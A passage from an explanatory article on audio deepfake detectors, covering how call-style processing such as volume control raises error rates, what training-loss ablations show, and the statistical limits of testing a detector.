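The two new losses nearly halved the EER after the full processing, compared with plain augmentation on the same kinds of data. They also lowered the EER of two other classifiers built on XLS-R, from 15.58% to 11.08% and from 14.76% to 11.76%.

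The researchers processed both genuine and fake speech, so a uniform shift in scores can't explain these increases in EER. The processing must have made the two classes harder to tell apart.

Automatic volume control had an even larger effect on the original AASIST, which has no pretrained front end. Its EER rose from 15.22% to 43.56% at that step, which is close to guessing. Volume control can also amplify leftover noise and distortion from the earlier steps, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of gain alone. Each step did much less harm when applied by itself.

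Further tests weakly support the argument about timing. The EER after the full processing was 10.48% without the time loss and 11.56% with a time loss but no attention, so comparing features without aligning them appears to be worse than not comparing them over time at all. The difference is only about one percentage point and could come from variation between training runs.

The test used different noise recordings and echoes from those in training, but the same processing software. It also didn't include the compression and data loss of a real call, which the researchers leave for future work.

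### Guarantees and unlisted edits

When their conditions are met, the guarantees of level normalisation and adaptive sampling hold for every recording, including speech from generators that don't exist yet. Training provides no such guarantee, as Chaman and Dokmanić's results with upside-down pictures showed.

Tests of a trained detector can give only statistical limits on its error rate. If a detector makes no errors on 100 randomly chosen edited clips, its true error rate on such clips is below 3%, with 95% confidence. If it makes no errors on 10,000 clips, the limit falls to 0.03%. These limits don't apply to other kinds of edits or to stronger versions of the same edit.

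Training is more useful when an edit is easy to simulate but hard to reverse. For example, developers can run a million clips through WebRTC's noise suppression without knowing how to undo it. However, the number of possible edits is a problem because the detector needs enough examples of each, and training on other edits does little to prepare it for some, such as modulation.

A developer can combine the approaches by normalising every recording after the augmentation step. Copies that differ only in volume then become nearly identical before they reach the network, so training doesn't need volume changes and can include more examples of fades, noise and call processing. Wu and colleagues don't test this combination. Comparing CLAD with and without normalisation, on genuine and fake clips altered by gains and fades, would show how much of its training still matters once the level is fixed.
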